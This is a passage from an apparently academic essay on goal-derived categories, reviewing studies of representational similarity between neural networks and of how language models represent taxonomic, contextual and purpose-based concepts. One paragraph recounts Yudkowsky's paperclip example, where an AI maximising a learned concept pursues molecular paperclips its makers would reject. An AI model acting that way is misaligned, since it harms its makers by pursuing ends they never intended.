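The category of things worth saving from a fire is the hardest case for Dupré. He says that real kinds reflect properties that things truly have, and the album does matter to the family. If that is enough to make a category real, almost any category with a purpose qualifies. If it is not, he needs a further condition that excludes the family's category but keeps the carpenter's cedar. One candidate is that the property must belong to the thing whoever owns it, as rot resistance does in cedar, whereas the album's importance depends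 on a particular family.

### Representing a category without using it

Agents that would not adopt a category for their own purposes may still be able to represent it. Suppose that an insurer keeps a record of everything in a family's house. At first the record contains only each item's price and weight:

| Item | Price | Weight | Previous owner | Would the family save it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
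| Ring A | £300 | 5 g | Grandmother | yes |
| Ring B | £300 | 5 g | A shop | no |
| Television | £300 | 12 kg | A shop | no |

As with the canary and the robin, no rule that uses only price and weight can separate the two rings. In general, an agent can work out a category from its existing representation only if any two items it represents identically are either both in the category or both outside it. Once the insurer also records previous owners, it can identify the ring the family would save. But it still pays the same amount for both rings, so the category doesn't help it set payments.

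An agent can therefore lack a category because it has lost the information it would need, as the insurer had at first, or because it has never put together the information it has. The second problem is much easier to fix, since the agent only needs a reason to think about the category.

This makes the positions above more compatible than they seem. Two agents could share abstractions such as "ring", "grandmother" and "owner", as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, and still disagree about what is worth saving. Someone who knew a family well enough could combine these abstractions to predict what it would save. Any well-informed agent could therefore learn the category *things this family would save*, even though *things worth saving* means something different to each family.

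Learning another agent's category from examples is riskier when someone will act on the result. Yudkowsky imagines training an AI to recognise paperclips and then giving it the goal of making as many as possible. Its concept might match its makers' for every object they had shown it, but also include tiny molecular paperclips, which they had never thought of and would have rejected. For ordinary purposes this hardly matters, because people can check whether something is a paperclip by trying to hold papers together with it. Another commenter on the essay explained that when people use a category to describe their surroundings, they can disagree about its boundary and still pick out the same things, because no borderline cases are present. A goal has to cover the borderline cases too, since an agent pursuing it may create them.

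## How training objectives affect neural network representations

Artificial neural networks allow a more direct test of whether learners with different objectives form different abstractions. A network turns each picture or sentence into lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer. Researchers can give two networks the same pictures and compare the lists. They can also choose what each network learns to do, whereas they can't assign people to careers such as landscaping.

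### Measuring similarity between networks

Researchers compare networks by how far apart the items are within each one, because the twelfth number in one network's list does not correspond to the twelfth in another's, and the lists may differ in length. Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems place the same items near to or far from one another. The distances below are invented.

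| | Canary to robin | Robin to dog | Canary to dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Network 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Network 3 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

One common measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, researchers find the k closest items in each network and calculate the share that the two networks have in common. If k is 1, networks 1 and 2 agree completely. In both networks, the canary and the robin are each other's nearest neighbours, and the dog's nearest neighbour is the robin. In network 3, the robin is closer to the dog than to the canary, so networks 2 and 3 agree on only two of the three items.

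Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the distances. Researchers convert each network's distances into a table of similarities, adjust it so that every row and column averages zero, and calculate

CKA = (sum of a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

where a and b are matching entries in the two tables. The result is 1 if the distances in one network are a fixed multiple of those in the other. It is .85 for networks 1 and 2, and .97 for networks 2 and 3. So by CKA network 2 is more like network 3, but by nearest neighbours it is more like network 1. Network 1 puts the two birds almost in the same place, which lowers CKA but doesn't change which item is closest to which.

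### The claim that capable networks converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in objective, data and architecture (the way their parts connect), and even if one processes pictures and the other text. Their main evidence came from pictures with captions. A vision network represented each picture, a language model represented its caption, and the researchers measured how often the two had the same neighbours (the items represented most similarly). More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision networks.

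The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's theory that the things people perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that similarity between networks cannot show that the networks have recovered the structure of reality. They use a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If dogs usually cause a certain internal state, but a horse in poor light sometimes does too, correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs or something broader. They suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. This matters for training objectives because two networks could represent items with the same distances between them and still use those distances for different purposes.

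### Does similarity carry over to other pictures?

Two networks might represent photographs of raccoons in much the same way but differ on sunflowers. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested this with 64 vision networks, which had three types of objective:

- **Supervised (30 networks).** The network learns to name the category of each picture from labels.
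- **Self-supervised (20 networks).** The network learns without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches or by matching two altered versions of the same picture.
- **Image–text (14 networks).** The network learns to match pictures with their captions.

The researchers used 23 sets of pictures. Ten showed varied everyday things, six covered a single subject such as flowers or pets, four were specialised (satellite and medical images), and three, such as textures, were what they called structured. For each set, they calculated the similarity (CKA) between every pair of networks, giving 2,016 values. They correlated the values from one set with those from another and called the result consistency. If three pairs of networks have similarities of .9, .7 and .5 for pets and .6, .4 and .2 for satellite images, the consistency is 1, even though all three similarities are lower for satellite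 images.

Consistency averaged .76, so pairs of networks that were relatively similar on one set of pictures were usually relatively similar on others. Consistency depended more on the training objective than on architecture or size. Image–text networks were the most similar to one another, but similarities among self-supervised networks were the most consistent. Similarities between image–text and supervised networks were the least consistent.

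Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised and image–text networks learn features suited to particular categories, and that these features transfer poorly to pictures outside those categories. Self-supervised networks don't have to learn specific categories. The researchers also mention other explanations, including that the layer they took from the self-supervised networks may be further removed from the task.

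The main pattern held for two other measures of similarity. It also held when the researchers picked six networks, one for each combination of three objectives and two architectures, and compared each with the larger groups. These checks make architecture an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out training data. Every supervised network was trained on one of two versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and no image–text network was trained on either. The comparison between these two groups was the least consistent, and their training data always differed. The researchers acknowledge that objectives and data overlap. The comparison between self-supervised and supervised networks is less affected, since 16 self-supervised and 21 supervised networks were trained on the same version of ImageNet.

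A smaller test compared versions of four architectures trained with the same general method on either ImageNet or Places365, a collection of scenes. Similarities among the Places365 networks were more consistent. Ciernik and colleagues attribute this to the data, but those networks also had to name scenes instead of objects, which changes the objective in the sense used here, so the test cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the objective.

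They also found that accurate networks represent some sets of pictures more similarly than others. Two networks that both classified flowers or pets well also represented those pictures similarly, but many pairs that did well on ImageNet had quite dissimilar representations. The researchers suggest that varied pictures offer more clues, such as the background, and so more than one way to classify them. If so, good performance on a task leads to similar representations only when there are few ways to do the task.

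### Similarity that arises by chance

Large networks can also seem similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two such reasons and proposed a correction for both.

The first is width, the length of a network's list of activations. Suppose researchers shuffle the captions so that each goes with the wrong picture. Any remaining similarity is due to chance. For nearest-neighbour overlap it averages k/(n − 1), or about .01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items, whatever the width. For CKA, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average as

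chance CKA = √(p × q) / (n − 1)

where p and q are roughly the numbers of independent ways in which each network's activations vary. With 1,024 items, chance CKA is about .10 if both numbers are 100 and .39 if both are 400. Wider networks usually have more ways to vary, so they can have a higher CKA even if they have nothing more in common.

The second reason is depth. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers to compare, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. There are 144 possible pairs between two 12-layer networks, and 2,304 between two 48-layer networks. The more pairs there are, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance.

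To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items many times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose a small pair of networks scores .40 with a threshold of .20, and a large pair scores .50 with a threshold of .40. The large pair has the higher raw score, but the calibrated scores are .25 for the small pair and .17 for the large one.

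They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using 1,024 captioned pictures, as Huh and colleagues had. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from .86 to .45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near .85. After calibration, distances between close neighbours did not match across networks. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart items are, and named this the Aristotelian view.

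With a correlation of .45, some of the global trend may remain. The trend in neighbours also provides little evidence on its own about the effect of objectives, because the language models all learn to predict text. It shows that better text predictors share more neighbours with vision networks, but not that the objective makes no difference.

"Converge" may also overstate the agreement. Shi and colleagues measured what share of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in vision and language networks. The median was .091 for 256 images and .0085 for 16,384, compared with about .039 and .0006 expected by chance. The overlap was therefore well above chance, but the networks shared less than one neighbour in ten on average. Part of the fall occurs because, with more images, the ten nearest neighbours are closer together and harder to tell apart. When Shi and colleagues raised the number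 of neighbours in proportion to the number of images, the overlap was much more stable.

### Is global convergence ruled out?

Gröger and colleagues compared a measure that uses only near neighbours and ignores the size of distances with measures that use all the items and depend on the size of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that either difference could explain the result. To separate the two, the paper adds a measure that covers all the items but ignores the size of distances. This measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins every item. In all three networks in the example, the tree links the canary to the robin and the robin to the dog.

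The overlap between the trees of vision and language networks generally rose with capability, even after calibration. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the trend weakened, as it did for nearest neighbours. On their account, networks converge on how items are connected across the whole set, but much less on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues point out that a spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language networks they studied, these made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats the information from a nearest-neighbour comparison, and is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems.

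They also argue that calibration may have removed the global trend. If the threshold grows faster than the raw score, larger networks will get lower calibrated scores, as in the invented example above. They tested this with four families of language models, using the highest score among all pairs of layers. The table shows the correlation between language model size and CKA.

| Family | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
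|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | .89 | −.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | .68 | −.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | .88 | .18 |
| Pythia | .93 | .89 |

The trend survived in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers instead compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not change the trend's direction in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

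That is a reasonable conclusion, but it gives little positive support for global convergence. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. With another method, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ changed from .70 to −1.00 for CKA and from .84 to −.92 for nearest neighbours. The evidence about neighbours is stronger overall, but it also depends on this choice.

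### Networks with the same objective

If objectives shape representations, giving networks the same objective should make their representations more alike. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested this with world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. In each model, a fixed, pretrained vision network turned scenes into activations, and a predictor learned to predict the next activations. The predictors had the same design and objective, but their vision networks had been trained in different ways. For example, one had learned by filling in missing parts of pictures, and another by matching pictures with text.

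Li and colleagues used five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope, and measured each predictor's nearest-neighbour overlap with a reference model that planned well. In most environments, predictors that started with quite different vision networks became more like the reference over ten rounds of training. They did not simply inherit this similarity from their vision networks, since overlap with the reference was usually lower in barely trained predictors than in the vision networks that fed them, and then often rose again. The predictors also did not generally become more like their own vision networks during training. When the researchers joined layers from two predictors with a small adapter, several combinations could still plan well.

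One model stayed different. Its vision network was a convolutional ResNet, while the others were transformers, and Li and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in architecture. However, this model also had the worst results in four of the five environments, so its vision network may have supplied less useful information. The study is good evidence that a shared objective can bring representations closer, but it did not test whether different objectives keep them apart.

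Networks trained on similar objectives can have similar representations in some layers and different ones in others. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. It divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was .875 before this point and .274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (.897) than on those most got right (.830), though mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share ways of processing the input but not ways of reasoning.

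The evidence doesn't fully support the second half of this conclusion. Later layers prepare the output, and the models use different token vocabularies, so some of the divergence may come from how they produce words. CKA may also exaggerate the similarity of the earlier layers. Models with random weights had a CKA of .864 with one another, compared with .612 for trained models. Usama and Chang take this as a sign that much of the similarity comes from architecture. Some of it could also be the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe.

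They also tested whether the models use the information they share. A classifier trained on one model's activations could predict with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the classifier relied on changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. This fits Landau and Keren's warning, since information that two networks both contain may have little to do with what either does.

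### Changing only the objective

The best test would keep the data and architecture the same and change only the objective. Shi and colleagues did this with two versions of contrastive learning, InfoNCE and the spectral loss. Both train a network to place two altered copies of a picture close together and other pictures further away, but they use different formulas to score how well it does so.

In a simplified mathematical model with enough data, networks with the two objectives learn the same order of distances but not the same distances. If d is the squared distance between two items under InfoNCE, the squared distance under the spectral loss is

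2 × (1 − e^(−d/2t))

where t is a setting called the temperature. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 0.2, 1 and 2 become about 0.36, 1.26 and 1.73. The largest was ten times the smallest and is now less than five times as large, but every item keeps the same nearest neighbours. Networks 1 and 2 in the first table differ in the same way.

Even in this model, learners need a great deal of data to agree on the exact order of the distances between test items. With eight items, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the full order after about 270 million examples, but 94 pairs did after about 17 billion.

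Real networks did not behave as the model predicts. Shi and colleagues trained networks on up to 500,000 small pictures. With the full 500,000, all 64 pairs of networks trained with different objectives disagreed even on which pictures were nearest neighbours. Correcting for a stretching of distances like the one in the formula removed only 15% of the difference left after simpler adjustments. Changing the contrastive formula can therefore go with a real difference in representation, most of which the theory does not explain.

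Measuring how much of this difference the objective caused requires knowing how much two networks with the same objective would differ. Shi and colleagues studied this with a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Doubling one of the network's internal values and halving it again in the last layer changes the internal distances but not the output, so the objective alone does not fix the distances. With the plainest training method, none of the 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances or neighbours at any finite sample size tested. With a small penalty on large weights, they agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. The objective in both cases was to reconstruct the input, so the training method alone could determine whether two networks matched.

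### How different are these objectives?

The comparisons vary in what they hold constant:

| Networks compared | Objective | Training data | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image–text and supervised | Differs | Differs | Varies |
| Self-supervised and supervised | Differs | Partly the same | Varies |
| Vision and language | Differs | Differs | Varies |
| Predictors in world models | The same | Same environments, different vision networks | The same |
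| Language models | Nearly the same | Differs | Varies |
| Two contrastive objectives | Differs slightly | The same | The same |

It is hard to say how much training objectives matter in general, because the comparisons with the largest differences in objective also differ in training data, and the one that isolates the objective changes it only slightly. Ciernik and colleagues' results suggest that objectives matter, but they don't show how much of the effect would remain if all the networks had learned from the same pictures.

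Most of these objectives are also broad. A network that has to name a thousand kinds of object must keep distinctions among many animals, vehicles and tools. A self-supervised network may have to tell almost any picture from any other, and a language model has to predict text on nearly every subject. Training on such an objective is like having many varied goals rather than one narrow goal, and large sets of varied goals tend to favour the same distinctions. Labels and captions also come from people, so supervised and image–text networks learn partly from human categories. Agreement among such networks is therefore weak evidence that learners with narrow objectives would form similar abstractions.

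Reinforcement learning would allow a clearer test because researchers can choose very different rewards for the same environment. They could reward one program for collecting dry branches and another for collecting straight ones. But rewards usually influence where a program goes, so the two would soon encounter different branches, and a difference in their representations could come from exposure, as it could with the tree experts. Training both on the same recorded experience would avoid this.

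The test would also need several runs with each reward. Shi and colleagues describe a small reinforcement learning task in which a run can end with either of two arrangements of features, depending on where it starts. If the probability of the first arrangement is q, two runs with the same reward end with the same arrangement with probability q² + (1 − q)². When q is .5, they match half the time, so a single pair of programs with different rewards could easily differ for reasons unrelated to the rewards.

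## Goal-derived and context-dependent concepts in language models

A language model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Many people in that text have goals, such as packing a suitcase or escaping a burning house, and these goals affect which words come next. Predicting text could therefore teach a model how people group things for a purpose, even though the model never has to pack or escape itself.

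Suppose a story reads "The smoke was getting thicker, so she picked up the baby and the", and the next word is "dog". In training, a language model's penalty for a prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If p is .1, the penalty is 2.30, and if p is .3, it is 1.20. In a story about people barricading a door, the model should give a high probability to "sofa" and a low one to "dog". A model that treats household things the same way in every story will build up a larger penalty than one that takes account of what the characters are trying to do.

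But a model can also get better at predicting text without representing anyone's goal. "Celery" often appears near "diet", so a model could learn that association without representing that dieters want few calories. Learning the association and learning the goal give different results only for combinations of things and goals that people have rarely written about, so these are the most informative cases to test.

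### Taxonomic categories in word representations

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 language models with human data from three 1970s studies, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 taxonomic categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing, so the comparison doesn't show how models represent goal-derived categories.

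A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers grouped the items by the similarity of their embeddings, with as many groups as there were human categories. They scored how well the groups matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Scores averaged about .45 for the embeddings that enter a model and about .55 for those at each model's best layer. BERT, a small model from 2018, reached .60, so size was not the most important factor.

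The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category's name (for example, "robin" to "bird") and correlated these similarities with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was .38 for BERT but below .2 for most models.

This is weak evidence that models lack information about typicality, because the researchers compared each item with a word for the whole category and so did not measure its family resemblance. Also, when Heyman and Heyman (2024) asked ChatGPT to rate typicality, its ratings correlated with people's at .60 to .64, according to Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, had found only modest sensitivity to typicality in earlier models.

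Pedrotti and colleagues found low agreement between people and models on narrower categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers and eight models to name types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and pasta. For the best model, which had 70 billion parameters, 82% of answers appeared in a large collection of Italian text. Many of the remaining answers followed the pattern of a real name, such as a "white Scotch fir" or a candelabrum with 13 arms. In Barsalou's account, people also combine familiar ideas into a new concept, but they then look for things that fit it, whereas the models produced the combination whether or not anything fitted.

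### Does compression leave out the goal?

Shani and colleagues also concluded that language models favour compact groupings, while human categories keep detail that makes them more flexible. They scored each grouping by

score = complexity + distortion

where a lower score is better. Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The models' groupings scored better than the human categories.

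This score doesn't take a person's goal into account. In the camping example, if "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, sorting the eight branches by dryness has a complexity of 1 and a distortion of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Sorting them by straightness also scores 1.5, so the score can't be used to choose between the two groupings, whether the camper wants kindling or a walking stick.

The information bottleneck, one of the methods the researchers adapted, can account for a goal. It favors groupings that preserve information about a chosen variable, such as whether a branch will burn. The researchers had no such variable for the human data and used similarity within groups instead. They also formed the models' groups with a procedure designed to make distances within each group small. People did not form their categories that way, so human categories were likely to score worse. The result does not show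 that human categories are inefficient for what people use them for.

### Ratings that depend on the context

A word's embedding alone contains no information about what someone wants to know. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead took representations from models as they responded to a prompt. Their main model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained only to predict text.

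In one task, the prompt paired descriptions with the words they described, and the model had to supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, it produced exactly the right word for 89% of everyday objects. Changing the examples had little effect on which objects the model represented as similar. This stability resembles what defenders of stable concepts say about people, but the examples gave the model no new purpose, so there was little reason for the similarities to change.

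The more relevant experiment used human ratings for 52 pairs of a category and a feature, such as animals and size. For each pair, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model the two extremes, such as an ant and a whale.
2. They asked it to rate each of the other animals, and recorded its internal representation each time.
3. They drew a line from the representation of the ant to that of the whale.
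4. They measured how far along this line each animal lay, and correlated the positions with people's ratings.

The median correlation was .817, and 48 of the 52 correlations were above .5. The weakest was for clothing rated by age. Leaving out the two extremes, whose positions were already in the prompt, lowered the median only to .795.

The ideal-dimension model of Voorspoels and colleagues also predicts typicality from an item's position along a line. They chose the line's direction to best fit people's ratings, whereas Xu and colleagues set it in advance from two examples. The high correlations Xu and colleagues found are therefore good evidence that a language model can order the same things differently when the relevant feature changes. With calories as the feature, the same method might well put celery ahead of an apple.

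The method did better than GloVe, an older set of embeddings in which each word has one fixed list of numbers, on most pairs. But the researchers built GloVe's scales from opposites such as "big" and "small" rather than from an ant and a whale, so some of the method's advantage may come from better endpoints. Building GloVe's scales from the same two animals would show how much.

These results don't demonstrate a goal-derived category, because the prompt supplied the feature. Someone packing for a camping trip has to work out that weight matters, that colour doesn't, and how much extra weight to accept for warmth. The researchers also recorded each representation just before the model stated a rating, so it may contain the answer to that question, much as patterns in the prefrontal cortex seemed to represent a judgement about a chair more than the chair itself.

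Text may also leave out some of the information people use to compare objects. When people chose the odd one out of three objects, the model's representations predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of about 68% set by disagreement between people. The predictions were wrong most often when people had relied mainly on colour, followed by texture. A category such as "things that would show up against snow" could therefore be harder for a model trained only on text.

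### Rearranging familiar words

In "ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations", Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether a prompt can change how a model represents words it has already learned. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "bird", at random on a grid. They then generated a long sequence of words by moving at random between neighboring squares, and gave it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The prompt never mentioned a grid.

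They measured the effect with Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between words that are neighbours on the grid. A simple example, with invented positions, has four words in a row: apple, car, bird, water.

| | Apple | Car | Bird | Water | Energy | Share of the total for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sequence | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 177 | .68 |
| After the sequence | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 27 | .15 |

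The last column guards against a misleading result, since energy would also fall if the model simply moved all the words closer together.

As the sequence grew longer, the energy fell and the words' representations formed a recognisable grid. Soon after the energy reached its lowest point, the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. In another version, the words formed a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. Their representations were still close together in an early layer but far apart in a later one.

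The new arrangement did not always replace the old one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual order still dominated the model's representations, and the scrambled order appeared in directions along which they varied less. The model could still follow the scrambled order when the sequence was long enough. It therefore kept both arrangements, whereas Mack and colleagues' study of insects left open whether new patterns in the hippocampus replace old ones.

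A model could do fairly well at this task by copying, because any word that followed "apple" earlier can validly follow it again. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Belief or Circuitry?* with sequences that mixed two arrangements. The model represented both at once, in separate directions, which is hard to explain by copying alone. When they altered these representations, the model's predictions changed in the expected direction. The researchers concluded that the model probably infers the arrangement and copies earlier steps at the same time.

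This is strong evidence that context can reorganise a model's representations, but the context was not a goal. "Apple" and "car" became similar because they kept appearing next to each other, which is closer to Rosch's correlational structure than to grouping by a goal. A family in a fire groups the dog with the photograph album because they want to save both, not because they have seen the two together more often than usual.

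### Representing a structure without using it

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues asked whether models can use such an arrangement for something else. They call a representation "inert" if researchers can detect it but it does not affect the model's response.

In the first experiment, four open models reliably predicted valid next words when they continued the sequence directly. They did poorly when the sequence was in a user's message and they had to reply with the next word, although they represented the arrangement just as well.

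In the second experiment, the prompt gave the sequence and then pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as moving two squares down the grid. The model had to apply the rule to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, the open models were right about 40% of the time. That is well above chance for a two-square move, but for a one-square move a model could score 33% by picking any neighbour it had seen. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so those models could often learn the rule itself.

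Models that write out their reasoning before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models made almost no errors when given the coordinates. These were leading models in 2025, and later ones may do better.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, improved the performance of all nine models they tested by giving them up to 32 worked examples before the test. Each example had its own sequence, rule and answer, and the words were in different places in each one. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used at most three examples and kept the words in the same places.

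The worked examples changed where the arrangement appeared in the models' representations and how much the answers depended on it, but did not make it easier to detect. When Matsutani and colleagues removed information about the grid, performance fell more in models that had seen worked examples, even after accounting for the effect of removing unrelated information. Examples based on a different type of grid also helped. The models therefore seem to have learned something about how to use an arrangement, not just what it was.

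### Systems that group things for a purpose

In *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) started from Barsalou's idea to build a vision system called OAK. Their opening example is "things to sell at a garage sale". OAK uses a network already trained to match pictures with captions and leaves it unchanged. For each way of grouping pictures, it learns a small set of extra inputs from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled pictures. Switching these inputs changes how the system groups the same pictures.

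In a test of labelling photographs by action, location and mood, OAK got all three right for 70% of the pictures, compared with 43% and 52% for two earlier methods. It also focused on suitable parts of each picture, such as hands for actions and faces for moods.

This is good evidence that one system can switch between groupings, but none of those groupings was goal-derived. A picture usually shows a person's mood or location, but not whether someone wants to sell a lamp. OAK also worked out each grouping from examples, whereas a person who knows the goal can start without any. Some other systems let a user state in words how to group pictures. Wang and colleagues describe one that writes a caption for each picture based on the user's criterion, then uses a language model to form the groups. Giving such a system a purpose as the criterion and comparing its groups with people's would test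 more directly whether it can form goal-derived groupings.

Word games come closer to ad hoc categories in that players have to find a connection nobody has named, though the connection serves no goal outside the game. In Codenames, one player gives a clue that links several words, and a teammate has to find them. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2024) found that language models could play with a wider range of teammates than earlier programs based on word embeddings. In Connections, players sort words into hidden groups, such as words that can follow "fire", and models of the same period scored below 50%.

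*HAZARD Challenge* (2024) tests how well programs rescue valuable objects from a simulated fire, flood or strong wind. A program that used a language model without special training did better than most of the alternatives. However, the score depends on finding and reaching objects as well as choosing them, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a program chose badly. For example, programs had trouble detecting objects hidden by flames.

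### A test using Barsalou's categories

None of these studies compares a language model's typicality ratings with people's for goal-derived categories. Barsalou's 1985 experiments offer a good design for this. Researchers could ask people and a model to rate the same items from the categories in his first experiment, then test how well family resemblance, ideals and frequency of instantiation predict each set of ratings. They would need new ratings from people because eating habits and clothes have changed.

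The pattern for goal-derived categories would help show what the model's ratings depend on. The first row gives Barsalou's partial correlations, and the other two give predictions.

| What the ratings follow | Family resemblance | Ideals | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The influences found in people | .05 | .44 | .51 |
| Overall similarity between members | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| How often texts mention an item with the category | Near zero | Near zero | High |

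Researchers should ask separately for "good" and "typical" examples, because people can answer the two questions differently. They should also record the model's representations with and without the goal in the prompt. If the representations of "slept in" and "forgot to set alarm" were closer together when the prompt said that someone needs an excuse for being late, the goal would have changed the model's representations as well as its answer.

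A model might match people's ratings because its training text included discussions of diets, or of Barsalou's results. His second experiment suggests a way to avoid this problem, because its category members were invented. Researchers could write new descriptions of people, including how much each one exercises, so that the model could not have learned the answer for any particular person from its training text. They could then call the group "lifeguards" in one prompt and "type K employees" in another. If the model behaves as Barsalou's students did, it will favour the people who exercise most under the first name and the average ones under the second.

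### Saying what matters and acting on it

Passing this test would show that a model can describe a human category, but not that it relies on the category when it does something else. A system can represent what other people value without choosing by it, like the insurer who can identify a family's treasured ring but pays the same for both rings. Xu and colleagues similarly note that models don't necessarily use the representations the study found when producing ordinary text.

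The two rings could also be used to test a program. The program would read a long record of a family's belongings, in which ring A came from a grandmother and ring B from a shop. In one version of the test, it would identify which ring the family would want to save. In the other, it would control a robot with time to carry out only one ring before a fire reaches the room, and its instructions would not include what the family cares about. Swapping the rings' histories should change the choice in both versions. If the choice changed only in the first, the program could describe the category but was not relying on it to control the robot.

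Two explanations would then be possible. The program might have failed to use what it had read about the grandmother, as the models that Lepori and colleagues tested often failed to use the grid. Or it might have used that information but chosen on another basis, such as resale value. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the test and mention the ring's history again just before the choice, without saying what to do about it. If the program then saved the grandmother's ring, the first explanation would be more likely. If it still didn't, researchers could make one ring more expensive and see whether the choice changed with the price.
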